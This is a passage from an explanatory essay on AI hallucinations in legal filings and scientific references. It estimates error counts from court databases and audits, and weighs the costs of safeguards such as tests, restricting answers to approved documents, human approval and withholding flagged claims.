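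An error rate depends on how many filings were prepared with AI and how many of those contained invented material. Nobody knows the first number, and the database includes only the filings with invented material that a court noticed and wrote about. If courts noticed one such filing in ten, 500 decisions would mean 5,000 bad filings. The number of entries could rise because more people use AI, lawyers check less carefully or judges check more carefully. The same limits apply to a British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

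Even the recent trend is uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. But the database also gains older decisions over time. If the quarterly counts include every 2026 case in the database, their sum of 1,390 leaves 944 entries from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total at the end of 2025 as 712, so more than 200 older decisions must have been added since. If the recent quarters grow in the same way, some or all of the decline could disappear.

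Fewer invented cases would also not prove that fewer legal arguments are wrong. On HalluHard's research questions, search removed most of one model's faulty references but hardly any of its misreadings of real sources. If the same happens in law, the remaining errors will be misreadings of real cases, as in *Farris*, which judges are less likely to spot.

Checking all documents gives a better count of invented references than counting only the ones that got caught. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. So expert readers also let invented references through, although searching for the titles would expose most of them. The audit doesn't count real papers that authors misdescribed,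 and it can't show whether the authors' AI tools had searched for sources.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the reader

Developers and employers can also build checks into the system to catch false statements before they reach a reader or lead to an action.

| Safeguard | Factor of harm it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests before accepting code | Chance that an error goes uncaught, and the number of errors if the model can retry | Time to write and run the tests |
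| Answer only from approved documents | Chance of a wrong answer | Questions that the documents don't cover |
| Require a person to confirm an action | Chance that an error goes uncaught | The reviewer's time and a delay to every action |
| Withhold unsupported claims | Chance that an error reaches the reader | True claims that the check rejects |

**Tests.** Even with search, the models tested on HalluHard sometimes invented packages or functions in their code. Running the code would expose many of these within seconds, because a program can't import a package that doesn't exist. Other mistakes only show up if there is a test for them. If the model writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Ordinary tests therefore miss far more errors than a proof checker does, and how many they miss depends on how thorough they are.

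Restricting a model to approved documents may reduce both hallucinated and accurate answers. In the 2024 audit, Ask Practical Law AI, a legal product that searches only its publisher's own articles, gave at most 16 fewer hallucinated answers per 100 questions than Westlaw's assistant, but also 23 fewer accurate ones. The products differed in other ways, so the restriction may not account for the whole difference. The restriction also protects users only if the approved documents are correct and up to date.

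**Human confirmation.** A person who must approve an action before it happens can stop an error while it is still easy to fix. This matters most for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment. But approval helps only if the person checks carefully. In the English prosecution, a second prosecutor confirmed the decision, and the lawyer in *Farris* spent hours on the draft, but both checks failed. These two cases don't show how many errors approvers stop, because successful approvals leave no court record.

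Having a person approve every action can take hours of review for each error stopped. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each action and catches a quarter of the errors. That is roughly the rate at which Kim and colleagues' participants rejected wrong answers that came with an explanation and links. The review takes 33 hours and stops 12 or 13 errors, or more than two and a half hours per error. If software can pick out 100 riskier actions that contain 30 of the errors, reviewing only those takes a little over three hours and stops seven or eight errors, or less than half an hour per error, but the other 20 errors go ahead without review.

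**Withholding claims.** Withholding the claims that a checker flags also removes some true ones, and the tests on shopping agents described earlier give enough detail to estimate how many. A language-model checker flagged about 110 of the 274 claims, and about 92 of those were false. Deleting the flagged claims would leave about 164, including about 64 false ones. The share of false claims would drop from 57% to 39%, but about 18 of the 118 true claims would also be deleted.

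When errors are rare, the check deletes far more true claims for each false one. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were false and the check performed equally well, it would delete about 145 true claims and 30 false ones, a ratio of nearly five to one.

### Fewer errors against more believable ones

Search could increase harm if it makes the remaining errors more convincing. On HalluHard's research questions, more of the hallucinated claims came with a correct reference when the models could search. Even invented references raise trust, so real references that don't support the claim may well raise it too.

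The reply is that search removes so many errors that a loss of vigilance among readers matters less. This argument is stronger if readers were not very vigilant to begin with. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted 78.2% of wrong answers that came with no explanation or links. If search cut the number of errors by more than about 22%, such readers would accept fewer errors than before, even if they believed every one that remained.

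Fan and colleagues tested two models with search on HalluHard. Search reduced their errors by an average of 50% and 29%, both above that mark. But one of the models showed no improvement on legal questions, so any loss of vigilance among users on those questions would increase the harm.

Careful readers have more to lose if citations make them check less carefully. For example, a lawyer who catches 80% of a chatbot's errors might switch to a grounded product that makes half as many. If the lawyer then catches fewer than 60% of them, more errors will get through than before. The court records can't show whether citations have this effect on professionals, because the records contain no comparison with the same lawyers using an ungrounded tool.

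The experiments also don't settle how people handle the most relevant kind of error, a false claim beside a real source that seems to support it. Models tested in HalluHard often made this error after searching. Kim and colleagues paired wrong answers with good sources, and agreement with those answers fell. Li and Aral paired identical answers with good and bad references, and trust rose equally with both. Neither study tested false claims that their sources seemed to support.

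The harm from each error and the number of questions people ask can change too. If search cuts errors by two thirds and readers catch the same share as before, total harm rises only if the number of questions multiplied by the average harm from an uncaught error more than triples. Use is growing. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That is only a fifth more users, but the survey can't show how many more questions each of them asked or how much more depended on the answers.
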